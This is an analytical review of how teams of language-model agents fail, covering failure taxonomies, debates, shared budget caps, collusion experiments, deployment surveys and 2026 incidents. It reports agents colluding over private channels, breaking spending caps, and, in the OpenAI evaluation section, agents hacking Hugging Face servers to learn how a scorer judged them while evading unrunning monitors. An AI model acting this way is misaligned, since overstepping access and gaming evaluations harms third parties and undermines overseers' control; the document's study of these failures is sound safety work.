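Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces from seven popular frameworks for building teams of language-model agents. After studying about 150 traces, they listed 14 ways a team can fail, in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Annotators who applied the list separately reached an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. They reached that score in rounds covering only 15 traces, so it shows that people can learn to apply the list consistently but is weaker evidence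 that the labels are reliable across all 1,642.

The models date from early 2025 or before, so the frequencies may not hold for today's teams. Later studies still use the list itself.

Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32% of the failures, which makes it sound as if a third of them came from interaction. The individual entries suggest otherwise:

| Failure in the "misalignment between agents" group | Share of all failures | Could an agent working alone do this? |
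|---|---|---|
| Reasoning doesn't match the action taken | 13.2% | Yes |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | Yes |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | Yes, if it can ask the user |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | Yes |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | No |
| Withholding information from another agent | 0.85% | No |

Only the last two require a second agent, and together they make up less than 3% of the failures. But the share caused by interaction could be much higher. An agent working alone can drift off its task, but it might do so more often when another agent's messages distract it. The label is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, someone has to give the same job to a single agent and compare the results.

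Cemri and colleagues note that teams of agents often do barely better than single agents on popular benchmarks. If dividing the work helps, something must be cancelling out most of the benefit, but an overall score doesn't show what.

In another simulation, Ma and colleagues made a more useful comparison than in their compensation test. A team had to choose a reviewer for a contract that contained a serious problem. In 149 of 240 runs (62%), the team bypassed the reviewer with access to the relevant company policy. The team also found the problem less often than the same model did when reviewing the contract alone, so the team structure got in the way of something the model could do. Removing the time pressure helped more than any other change the researchers tried.

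The 2025 list also fits some systems better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the list with failures among agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some failures on the list, such as losing the conversation history, depend on the agents sharing one process, so they don't arise when each agent keeps its own record. Other failures are missing from the list because they occur only among agents with different owners. A count of failures within one company's team is therefore weak evidence about agents that meet on a marketplace.

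### Debates that settle on a wrong answer

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over further rounds. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues ran debates on 7,300 tasks from eight sets of questions on subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and coding. The agents used open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, all weaker than the best models of 2026. The agents got 3,543 tasks wrong, and the study examined the 3,211 that went beyond one round.

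Its main findings are that 94.9% of the failed debates included a failure to recover from a mistake, and 83.4% included a problem with how the group reached agreement. These high rates are not very surprising, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to recover from a mistake.

Of the 500 successful debates used for comparison, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%. But agents agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones, and stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60% and 8%, respectively. The language model that labelled the errors wasn't given the outcomes of the debates, although it could sometimes have inferred them.

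Would the agents have done better without talking? The first round gives a rough answer, because the agents have not yet seen one another's replies. Adding up the changes that Pitre and colleagues report gives the following:

| Question set | Majority correct after round one | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 7.2% | 63.0% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 41.3% | 61.3% |
| MuSiQue (combining facts) | 21.1% | 35.6% |
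| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.3% | 66.0% |
| FinQA (finance) | 36.8% | 47.7% |
| Ethics | 70.5% | 61.5% |
| All six | 38.7% | 55.8% |

Debate helped on five of the six sets. A study that looks only at failed debates can easily give the opposite impression.

The ethics results are the exception and the best evidence here of a multi-agent failure. Debate turned a correct majority into a wrong final answer in 12.25% of cases and did the reverse in 3.25%. Agents who were right but in the minority lost the argument in 28.75% of cases and won it in under 2%.

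However, the comparison probably overstates the benefit of debate, because a single agent might also improve with a second attempt and the same evidence. The jump in medicine, from 7% to 63%, is so large that persuasion alone is unlikely to explain it.

Letting agents look things up cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on the two sets that require combining facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but suppressed correct minority answers more often.

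*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar cases. In one, criticism from other agents eliminated a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence.

Poor checking also turns up in runs that succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the 2025 list to its own agents and found that they wrongly approved a result in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with one model, and in 94% and 50% with another. (The overall frequencies it gives for the listed failures match those of Cemri and colleagues, so they shouldn't count as a second measurement.)

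### Permitted payments that break a shared cap

Suppose a company lets three service agents each grant a customer up to $40 in credit, but caps the total at $100. The customer complains to all three. The first two grant $40 each. The third checks only its own limit and grants another $40, which brings the total to $120.

Individual spending limits guarantee a shared $100 cap only if they add up to no more than $100, so three agents with equal limits could each spend at most $33.33. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves more generally that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. With a budget of 10, two agents can each validly spend 6, for a total of 12. More checking between them doesn't help if neither can see the total.

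It offers two remedies. One is to split the budget into fixed quotas, such as the $33.33 limits. This is safe but inflexible, since the billing agent couldn't grant $60 for a serious billing error even if the other two agents had paid nothing. The other is a central ledger that checks the total when each payment goes through.

That check can fail if two agents make it at the same moment. If the ledger shows $40 already paid, each agent sees $60 left and pays $40, and the total again reaches $120. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) therefore suggests that an agent should reserve part of the limit before it spends, so that no other agent can use that part. Even then, an agent that gets no reply to a payment request can't tell whether the payment went through. If it tries again, the customer may be paid twice, unless the payment service recognises the repeated request.

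The compensation test by Ma and colleagues, in which 47 of 60 runs broke the cap, used tighter limits than the example. Each agent could approve $20 by itself and the cap was $40, so a third full payment was enough to break it. All ten models broke the cap in at least some runs. Five broke it in all six of their runs, and the best two each broke it in two of six.

Unlike in the proof, any agent could find the total by checking the payment history, so the failure was partly due to a lack of diligence.

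The repaired workflow's 20 clean runs are unlikely to be luck. Even if the model in the retest would have broken the cap in only a third of its runs without the repair, the chance of 20 clean runs would be about 0.03%.

### What gets lost when agents pass work on

Three other simulations by Ma and colleagues looked at what happens to information and judgement as work moves between agents.

In one test, an agent asked a specialist agent for information on behalf of someone who was allowed to see only part of it. Restricted information reached that person in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have asked what the person was allowed to see, but never did, and the first agent passed on 70 of the specialist's 73 improper disclosures. Performance ratings leaked in 21 of 30 runs and salary details in none of 30, likely because the models already treat salaries as private but needed the company's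 rules for the rest.

Another simulation followed a discount that a finance manager had favoured but nobody had approved. The information passed through a summary, a customer database and a sales forecast before an agent emailed the customer. In 38 of 150 runs, the email was wrong about whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval. But the workflow caught 60 of 96 mistakes before they reached the customer. A single agent handling every step would have had fewer chances to garble the message, though perhaps also fewer to notice an error.

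The third tested whether agents give in to authority. Someone falsely suggested to a reviewing agent that an outside supplier had caused an incident. Agents publicly blamed the supplier in 20% of runs when the suggestion came from a vice-president with power over them, and in 1.7% when it came from an intern. A smaller test tried to separate the effect of the title from that of the power. Power seemed to raise errors by 25 percentage points and the title didn't, but with 12 runs per condition this could be chance (p = 0.07). A language model played the vice-president, but the failure doesn't depend on that, because a person could have sent the same messages.

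No model was the safest in all five simulations, and how well a model did in one only weakly predicted how well it did in another. Repairs reduced the targeted failures to 3 in 100 new runs, but an auditing agent that examined those runs reported 30 other findings, most of them related risks or ordinary operational failures. A company that tested only for the failures it had already thought of would have missed these.

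### A reserve that the agents drained

Agents can also harm one another without exchanging any messages. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four agents in charge of electricity supplies that drew on a shared, self-renewing reserve. Each agent had spare power by day and needed power at night. It could store energy, reduce its own demand, contribute to the reserve or draw from it. Each agent was told to keep its own supply going and couldn't see what the others had put in or taken out. In each run, all four agents used the same model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3.

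The reserve refills fastest when it is half full, so if agents keep taking slightly more than it regrows at that level, it shrinks faster and faster. Suppose it holds 100 units when full and regrows by 0.4 × S × (1 − S/100) units a round, where S is the current level. At 50 units it regrows by 10, so if the agents take 12, it falls to 48. At 20 units it regrows by only 6.4, so taking 12 reduces it by 5.6 units instead of 2.

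The experiment varied only how fast the reserve could regrow. All three models preserved the reserve when the demand that the agents' own supply didn't meet was no more than the maximum regrowth. When this unmet demand exceeded the maximum regrowth by 10% or 20%, all three overdrew the reserve. At 20%, the average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7, and the agents later had less energy for themselves.

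They could have avoided this by accepting less energy early on. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that the reserve would survive if a planner acted for the whole group. It would survive even if each agent cared only about its own supply but valued the next round at 95% of the current one. The reserve ran down only when the agents in the calculation cared less about the future, and the language models behaved like these impatient agents.

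That result makes it less clear that the failure came from interaction. If selfish but patient agents would have kept the reserve, acting separately wasn't enough to drain it. A fair test would put one language model in charge of all four supplies. If it also drained the reserve, the main problem would be short-sightedness, which an agent can have on its own. Comparing the agents with the study's planner can't settle this, because the planner is a calculation, not a language model.

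The agents also lacked monitoring and penalties, which help some human communities sustain shared resources, according to research that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite. The agents couldn't communicate either. Still, the study shows that agents can ruin a scarce shared resource for themselves when they have selfish instructions and no rules. In GovSim, an earlier test that the study discusses, most groups of language-model agents also failed to preserve a renewable resource.

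### Collusion in words and in actions

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would collude if two of them had a private channel. The agents had to divide up work, such as software tasks, to get the best result for the whole group. The two with the channel were chosen at random, and nobody told them to collude. Each of nineteen models was tested in the same ten starting situations, with and without the channel.

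One measure of collusion was a language model's rating of the agents' messages from 0 to 5. The other was a calculation comparing how well the pair and the other agents did from their choices.

According to the abstract, most models show "a propensity to collude", but the results are weak evidence for this as a description of what the agents did. The pair gained an advantage with 11 of the 19 models. If the channel had no effect and each model had an even chance of showing an advantage, 11 or more would do so about a third of the time. The average gain was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true average could easily be zero.

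The change in what the agents wrote is more reliable. The average rating rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. But this is about half a point, and in one version of the scale a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In an example the study gives of unprompted collusion, one agent tells the other which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which would be good practice in most workplaces. Nakamura and colleagues conclude in an appendix that the effect is mainly in the communication. They found a significant gain in actions when they ran GPT-4.1-mini on 50 situations, but they had picked that model because its first result was high.

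The agents colluded more readily when told to. A pair instructed to maximise their joint reward gained an advantage with 15 of the 19 models. Some attempts to manipulate the other agents backfired because both colluders went for the same task. In a hospital simulation, colluders succeeded more reliably if one of them controlled the supplies. Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims both reduced collusion significantly.

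These results suggest that a private channel isn't enough to make agents work against their task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a channel too, but many also had tasks they couldn't pass honestly, which gave them something to gain. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two cases differ in many other ways.

### Language models as rival sellers

Competing sellers have an obvious reason to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite market experiments from 2024, by Fish and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, in which language-model agents reached collusive outcomes or divided up a market without being explicitly told to. Researchers have since tested language models in double auctions, where both buyers and sellers make offers.

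The reviewed research also shows that language models play repeated games differently depending on how the task is worded, even when the incentives stay the same. This makes it hard to generalise from one pricing experiment. It also means a company could unintentionally make its pricing agent more or less likely to collude by changing a sentence in its instructions.

An experimenter can check whether a model overcharges regardless of what its rivals do by running it against a seller that never adjusts its price in response. The German petrol study similarly used stations without nearby competitors. In a simulation, the experimenter also sets the costs and demand, and so can calculate the competitive price instead of inferring it.

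### Two weeks with live email and chat

The tests so far took place in artificial environments. *Agents of Chaos*, the two-week adversarial test by Shapira and colleagues, came closer to ordinary use because its agents had working email and chat. The exchange of messages that ran for at least nine days lasted well over half of the test.

The exchange needed at least two agents, like the all-night conversations in Anthropic's shop, and it shows that such loops can last much longer than a night. A simulation that stops after twenty rounds, or a test with a strict budget, would not show how long a loop can last. In practice, though, a budget is also the simplest way to stop one.

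How long a loop lasts is a poor guide on its own to how much harm it does, which also depends on what the agents can do and what each message costs. Nine days of occasional short messages might cost very little, while the runaway address job described earlier cost more than $100 in under four hours.

### From a test result to a rate in real use

*Agents of Chaos* can't be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use because its testers were trying to cause trouble, and less adversarial tests have a similar problem. In the energy experiment, changing one setting made the agents drain the reserve instead of preserving it. The failure rate in real use would depend on how often real systems face that kind of scarcity, which the experiment wasn't designed to measure.

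An average over several conditions has the same problem. The 62% of contract reviews that went wrong comes from eight conditions with 30 runs each, while the baseline condition alone gives 77% (23 of 30). Ma and colleagues weighted the conditions equally so that they could compare them, but there is no reason to think they are equally common in offices.

Tests like these show which conditions produce a failure, but they can also miss failures. Pitre and colleagues point out that their debates don't cover agents that work together for a long time through shared files, memory and tools, as agents in many practical systems do.

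To estimate a failure rate in real use from a test result, we need to know how often the test's conditions occur. Suppose agents break the compensation cap for 78% of customers who behave like the opportunistic one in the simulation, and never for anyone else. They would then break it for 3.9% of all customers if one in 20 behaves that way, but for only 0.08% if one in 1,000 does. The simulation can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because Ma and colleagues decided in advance how the customer would behave.

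## Are interacting agents still rare, or used only in simple settings?

How often the conditions in these tests occur in real use depends on how many deployed agents interact, and in what settings. The evidence on this is limited, consisting mainly of one set of interviews, one survey and some figures from a single AI company. Most of it suggests that companies still seldom design agents to work together, at least outside software development.

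### What companies say they run

For a 2026 study for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups that sell agents. They found that in mid-2026 organisations had several agents but rarely set them up to work together. They had yet to see an organisation deliberately link agents from different business functions.

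The main exception was coding tools, in which a coordinating agent splits a job into parts and starts worker agents to handle them in parallel.

Some customer-facing systems also had several components, but these mostly passed a query along. For example, a router agent might send a billing question to a billing specialist. Often only one agent was active at a time, and the specialist received the full original context, so Reid and colleagues see little room for miscommunication or other multi-agent failures.

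The interviews are a weak basis for estimating how many companies use connected agents. Reid and colleagues describe their sources as "a selection of industry representatives", thank ten people for consultation on industry practice, and give no percentages in their account of current use. Even if ten randomly chosen companies had all reported no connected agents, the true share of companies using them could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The sample also wasn't random, and it included insurers and financial companies, which may be more cautious than most because of regulation.

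For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in production or in a pilot, but every question was optional, so many of the figures are based on fewer systems.

Of the 67 systems whose builders named the main users, 62 served people and five served other software, which may or may not have included agents. In 68% of systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One insurance system always looked up the coverage, then checked whether the treatment was medically necessary, then identified risks.

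None of these figures measures interaction directly. A system that serves people can contain several agents. Of 22 systems, 59% used more than one AI model, but a second model isn't necessarily a second agent. Some teams used the additional model only to turn text into speech.

Pan and colleagues recruited participants through their own networks and events for agent developers, and warn against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The data are also about a year old. The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and better models may have since led some of them to loosen their limits.

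### Coding tools and the choice of unit

The exception for coding tools may be more important than it sounds. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic data in which software engineering makes up nearly half of all tool calls (the individual actions agents take through software), far more than any other field.

The Australian interviews describe organisations, while these data count actions, so they can give very different impressions of how common interacting agents are. For example, a company might have nine assistants that each work alone and one coding tool in which a coordinator runs 20 workers. Only one of its ten systems would be multi-agent, but that system would contain 21 of its 30 agents.

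Not every coding session uses worker agents, and it is hard to find out what share do. Anthropic sorts sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, into nine kinds of work, one of which is orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines. Even an exact share for that category would be a poor measure of interaction between agents, because the category also includes ordinary automation. Each session also gets only one label, so a session that builds a new feature with five worker agents would probably count as building.

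A survey by Anthropic found that 57% of organisations deployed agents for work with several stages, including 16% that used them for processes spanning several teams. These figures seem to show much wider use than the Australian finding does, but the two are compatible because a single agent can carry out many stages and serve many teams. Anthropic also sells agents, so it benefits from the impression that they are widely used.

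### Counting agents or counting interactions

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. This is the largest published figure for agents at work. If it held all month, the agents worked about 22 million hours in total.

How much they interacted is another matter. It depends on how Anthropic arranges their work, as some hypothetical arrangements show:

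| How 30,000 agents might work | Linked pairs of agents |
|---|---|
| Each works alone and shares nothing | 0 |
| Teams of five, with a coordinator linked to each of four workers | 24,000 |
| Teams of five in which every agent reads the others' messages | 60,000 |
| All read and change the same set of files | About 450 million |

The last row counts every pair of agents that could affect each other, though most never would. A link also doesn't show how much two agents communicate, which might be one message in a month or a thousand in an hour.

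Anthropic's other figures don't show how often agents interact. It analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August, which is about 45 per agent per hour if they all came from this platform. But that total would count a decision to run a private test the same as a decision to message another agent. Mint reports that the company designed its monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, so Anthropic evidently expects some interaction. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic plans to keep publishing these measurements. They would be much more useful here if they included a count of agents that read or change one another's work.

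A small group of agents can interact far more than a large one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration from April 2026 in which nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem for a total of 800 hours, or about 89 each. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings through a common forum, where any of the 36 pairs could influence each other. Nine agents would barely change a count of 30,000, but they may have interacted more than thousands of agents working alone.

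The opposite error is to record no interaction because the agents were designed to work separately. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of such agents in its July test, and about 1,200 of them ended up on a shared message board.

### Links that nobody planned

Similar links can form in an ordinary office. Reid and colleagues note that agents working for different employees may interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Suppliers are building agents into office software, so non-technical staff get them by default.

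A company can truthfully say it has not built a multi-agent system and still have many agents that interact. Suppose each of its 200 employees has an assistant that can move meetings, and the company holds 100 meetings a week with five employees each. Each meeting involves ten pairs of assistants, so there are 1,000 opportunities a week for one assistant to disrupt another's plans.

Databases can connect agents too. About 90% of the systems for which Pan and colleagues have this information take in data from databases. If another agent can write to such a database, it can affect what the agent reading it knows. Many of these databases may have no agent writing to them, but one could start doing so without any change to the agent that reads them.

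Consumer agents can connect to a company's agents from outside. Reid and colleagues give the examples of OpenClaw and Hermes, which pursue open-ended requests with a high degree of autonomy. A consumer can start using one without asking a risk or compliance department, and such agents are beginning to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. Of the 67 systems in the survey by Pan and colleagues, 27 mainly served external customers. Any of these could become part of a multi-agent system as soon as a customer uses an agent to contact it.

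Planned coordination was therefore probably still rare outside software development in mid-2026. It is much less certain that interaction in general was rare, because these unplanned links don't appear in anyone's list of systems.

### What each kind of failure needs

Agents might also interact often but in settings too simple for much to go wrong. "Simple" can refer to at least five things:

- *Number of agents*: how many can affect one another.
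- *Strength of coupling*: how much, and how quickly, one agent's action changes what another does.
- *Length of task*: how many rounds the agents go through before they finish or someone checks.
- *Conflict of goals*: whether one agent can gain from another's loss.
- *Freedom to change the environment*: what an agent can alter, from a single price to the computer it runs on.

A setting can be simple in some of these ways but not in others. The Amazon booksellers' two programs could each change only one price, but each price depended directly on the other, and nothing limited how many times the programs could respond to each other.

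Manheim's models and the cases described so far suggest the following minimum requirements:

| Failure | Agents | Coupling | Length | Conflict of goals | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a shared threshold | Two | Through a shared total | One round | Not needed | Change one quantity |
| Runaway loop | Two | Strong, in both directions | Many rounds | Not needed | Change one number |
| Clash over a resource | Two | Through something scarce | One round | Not needed | Bid for it or take it |
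| Tacit collusion | Most rivals in a market | Strong and fast | Many rounds | Sellers against buyers | Set a price |
| Exploiting another agent's weakness | Two | One direction is enough | Long enough to learn the weakness | Needed | Influence the other's options |
| Faking or hiding evidence | Two | One direction is enough | Can be short | Needed | Add or withhold information |
| Taking control of another agent | Two | One direction is enough | Can be short | Needed | Reach its computer or data |

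Two agents are enough to produce nearly every failure in the table. The number of agents matters most for failures that involve a threshold, where five agents might run for years without a problem and adding a sixth might then exceed the limit.

Of the five, only coupling is required in some form for every failure. It can be hard to see when agents are linked by a shared total instead of messages.

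Giving agents more freedom makes accidental failures harder to foresee. Manheim points out that when agents don't coordinate, they may find it easier and more rewarding to manipulate things that no other agent is manipulating yet. An agent that can run commands has many more such options than a program that can only set a price, and the agent's designers can't set a safe limit for a quantity they haven't thought of.

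### What the usual limits prevent

Companies often keep their agents simple on purpose. Of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, six let their agents only read information, and three ran them in isolated or simulated environments. Others restricted what agents could access, although one team said its agents could get around those restrictions when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

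A limit on steps works well against loops, and would have stopped the runaway address job early. If the booksellers' programs had each paused for a human check after ten price changes, a book that started at $135 would have reached about $1,450. That is still far too high, but a person would have had a chance to notice.

A step limit doesn't prevent failures that happen in a single round. The eight executors that overloaded a data service needed only one step each. Read-only access wouldn't have prevented the overload either, because a request for data counts against the shared allowance even if it changes nothing.

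Human approval helps only if the reviewer has the information needed to spot a problem. In the compensation simulation, a reviewer who saw one payment at a time, without the customer's history, could have approved every payment that broke the cap.

If only one agent works at a time, agents can't compete for a resource at once or reply to each other for hours. But the service agents in the compensation simulation also took turns, and they still usually exceeded the cap. Reid and colleagues are probably right that little can go wrong within one conversation when the next agent receives everything the customer said. The risk is greater when the customer comes back a week later and a different agent doesn't look up the earlier conversation.

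### Can rudimentary agents cause serious failures?

Manheim described the multi-agent failures seen by the time he wrote as "minimally disruptive". He did not expect catastrophic failures from the fairly rudimentary agents then in use, because many of the failure types he described become more of a problem as agents become more sophisticated. He also expected failures to get worse as agents became more numerous.

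The Amazon prices fit his description, but for a different reason from the one he gives. Two programs that each did one multiplication were enough to produce a runaway price, and the damage stayed small because nobody had to buy the book. If a purchasing program had been set to pay whatever the site charged, the same two programs could have cost its owner millions of dollars.

Faster rounds could also have made things worse, even if the programs were no smarter. Someone had about seven weeks to notice the climb because the programs ran one round a day, but at one round a minute they would have had less than an hour.

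The 2010 flash crash is a stronger counterexample. The selling program followed a very simple rule, though some of the other programs involved were more sophisticated, and thousands of trades went through at absurd prices. Manheim could reply that this was not a catastrophe, because the market recovered quickly. But it was much worse than a nuisance, and it happened years before he wrote.

Manheim's own models also give reasons to worry about less capable agents. He notes that when agents compete for a resource, a less capable one may win it and then use it badly, which harms its own goals. The severity of an accidental failure depends mostly on what the agents control and how quickly someone can stop them. Capability matters mainly because people tend to give more capable agents more control.

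Manheim's argument is stronger for deliberate manipulation, which requires some model of the other agent. The seller who opens fifty shops to get a few perfect ratings has to know how the purchasing agent chooses, while a program that only multiplies a rival's price doesn't need to know how the rival makes decisions. Manheim mentions research on "stealing" models, which an opponent could use to learn how its victim makes decisions.

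However, only the attacker needs this ability. Manheim expects simple agents to be manipulated by agents that model them more accurately, and he cites Sandberg's point that slower systems are more vulnerable to faster ones. Keeping an agent simple makes it less likely to manipulate others but may make it an easier target.

The language-model agents of 2026 can form theories about how another system works. In the July attack, many of them broke into a company's servers partly to learn how a scorer would judge them. Their theories were sometimes wrong, and the scorer wasn't necessarily an agent, but this is much closer to what Manheim feared than anything a pricing rule could do. It's harder to say how much of the damage came from the agents' sophistication, because they also had large budgets, weakened safeguards and a route to outside systems. A less capable model might have caused some harm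 with the same freedom.

### How much of the scarcity can these explanations carry?

Language-model agents with different owners still interact little, which convincingly explains the lack of known failures between them, such as collusion or one company's agent exploiting another's. Companies rarely connect agents even across their own departments, and consumer agents have only started to contact companies' customer services. In the German petrol market, by comparison, economists reported higher margins within about three years of pricing software becoming widely available to competing stations. Until language-model agents compete on a similar scale, the lack of such a case is weak evidence about how safe they would be.

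A lack of interaction explains much less about why so few failures are reported among teams of agents inside AI companies. Agents worked 22 million hours on Anthropic's platform in August. If only 1% of those hours involved interaction, and a multi-agent failure occurred once in every 10,000 hours of interaction, the platform would have had about 22 failures that month. The ROGUE-AI catalogue lists eight incidents in multi-agent settings across all companies. Both assumed rates could be far too high, but with so many agents at work, interaction would have to be extremely rare to explain the gap by itself.

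A low failure rate could explain part of the difference, especially in coding. Reid and colleagues point out that software can check code automatically and that mistakes surface quickly. If two coding agents make incompatible changes, a failed test may reveal the conflict before the code reaches a user. This is a plausible reason for few serious failures in software development, but it wouldn't apply to contract negotiations or customer refunds.

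The simplicity of current systems can also explain why long loops and deliberate manipulation are uncommon in ordinary products. Most of the agents surveyed by Pan and colleagues pause for human input within ten steps, and agents with the same owner usually have little to gain from deceiving one another. These protections depend on how agents are used, so they could weaken quickly. A company might raise the step limit to save staff time, or half its customers might start sending agents to seek bigger refunds.

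The use of agents only in simple settings does not explain well why so few threshold failures and clashes over shared resources are reported. These failures need only two agents, one round of interaction and a limited shared resource, which many offices already have. If agents in those offices often affect one another, such failures should be happening, although many would be minor, such as a meeting being moved twice in an afternoon.

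## Do failures go unnoticed or unreported?

Minor failures could be common in offices and still leave almost no public record, because a case can be lost at any of four steps. The agents' actions have to be recorded, and then someone has to recognise the failure, attribute it to interaction between agents, and make it public. If three-quarters of cases survive each step, about 32% reach the public as multi-agent failures, and if half survive each step, about 6% do.

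A case lost at the attribution step may still become public under another label, such as a security breach or a software fault.

### Ten weeks of signals at OpenAI

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented example, because OpenAI later published dates for what its agents did and what its staff noticed. The sequence below comes from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day.

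| Date in 2026 | What happened | Where the signal was lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note on a shared service asking other agents for a missing file | Recognition: OpenAI mentions nobody who noticed it then |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Recognition: one team knew, but no adequate response followed |
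| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board | Recognition: on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident and took the service offline | Attribution: leaders didn't grasp the significance of the messages |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | Attribution: OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
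| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation | Attribution: nothing yet pointed to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack | Not lost: OpenAI told the public on 21 July |

Recording worked best. When OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, it kept the stored data, and its investigators could later trace the agents' use of the service back to 20 April. But OpenAI's automated monitors, which check agents' reasoning for misbehaviour, weren't running on these evaluations, so the records could help only once someone suspected a problem.

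The handling of the signals of late May and 27 June is harder to excuse, because people saw the agents communicating. In June the responders identified both the message board and the evaluation that the agents came from. That was most of what they needed to recognise a multi-agent failure, but the evaluation continued. About a week later, the leaders who dealt with the outage still didn't understand that the agents had a message board or why it mattered. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how this happened.

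The company's two accounts differ slightly on how serious this was. The technical report says that, in hindsight, early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. The shorter account says they "should have", which fits the dates better.

In early July, OpenAI treated the problem as a break-in to one of its services. Staff revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route the agents had found, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. These steps were a reasonable response to a single compromised service, but they left the agents with impossible tasks and a tendency to look for one another. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board by the next day.

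None of the alarms was for communication between the agents. The June alert was for suspicious network activity, the July incident began with an outage, and the 19 July alert was for unusual use of credentials. The agents had built their first message board with access that OpenAI had given them, so posting a note wouldn't have looked like an intrusion. If they had only passed one another bad advice, without breaking into anything or overloading the service, these alarms probably wouldn't have gone off.

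OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack with Hugging Face's help. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives this account, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found while investigating its agents. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI might have made the link alone, since it had found the credentials itself, but learning this probably saved it time. By 20 July, 69 days had passed since the first note and a week since the attack ended.

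The California Attorney General's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI missed the note of 12 May, a problem that better monitoring could fix. But it saw the alert of 27 June and ignored it, so more monitoring alone wouldn't have helped.

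OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible but probably optimistic, because the company improved its methods using what it learned from this incident. Its new rule for responders may matter more. Responders are expected to pause the activity behind any alert rated most severe unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If OpenAI had given the June alert that rating, the rule would have stopped the evaluation, because the responders had found that the activity was real.

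### Breaches that came to light months later

Other breaches in 2026 also took a long time to become public, but most involved agents that acted alone, so they are not evidence about failures among interacting agents.

Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents from tests overseen by the same contractor, Irregular Security. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organisations at the end of July, in tests dating back to April. Google confirmed its case in September.

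Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames an error in setting up the tests and says his firm solved the problem on "the same day where everything happened". If he means the day of the breaches, someone knew about them well before the public did, and the delay would be a failure of reporting. If he means the day Irregular discovered the error, the breaches may have gone unnoticed until then, and the delay would be a failure of detection. Lahav has given too few technical details to tell which it was.

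In another case, the recipient had the evidence from the start. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes how Anthropic had a Claude model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October, 83 days later.

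Outsiders found a third case. On 28 September, the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The attempts apparently failed. Transluce thought they resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's agents but couldn't confidently link them to the company. Nobody can ask for the agents' traces without knowing who ran them, so we can't tell whether the agents were working together.

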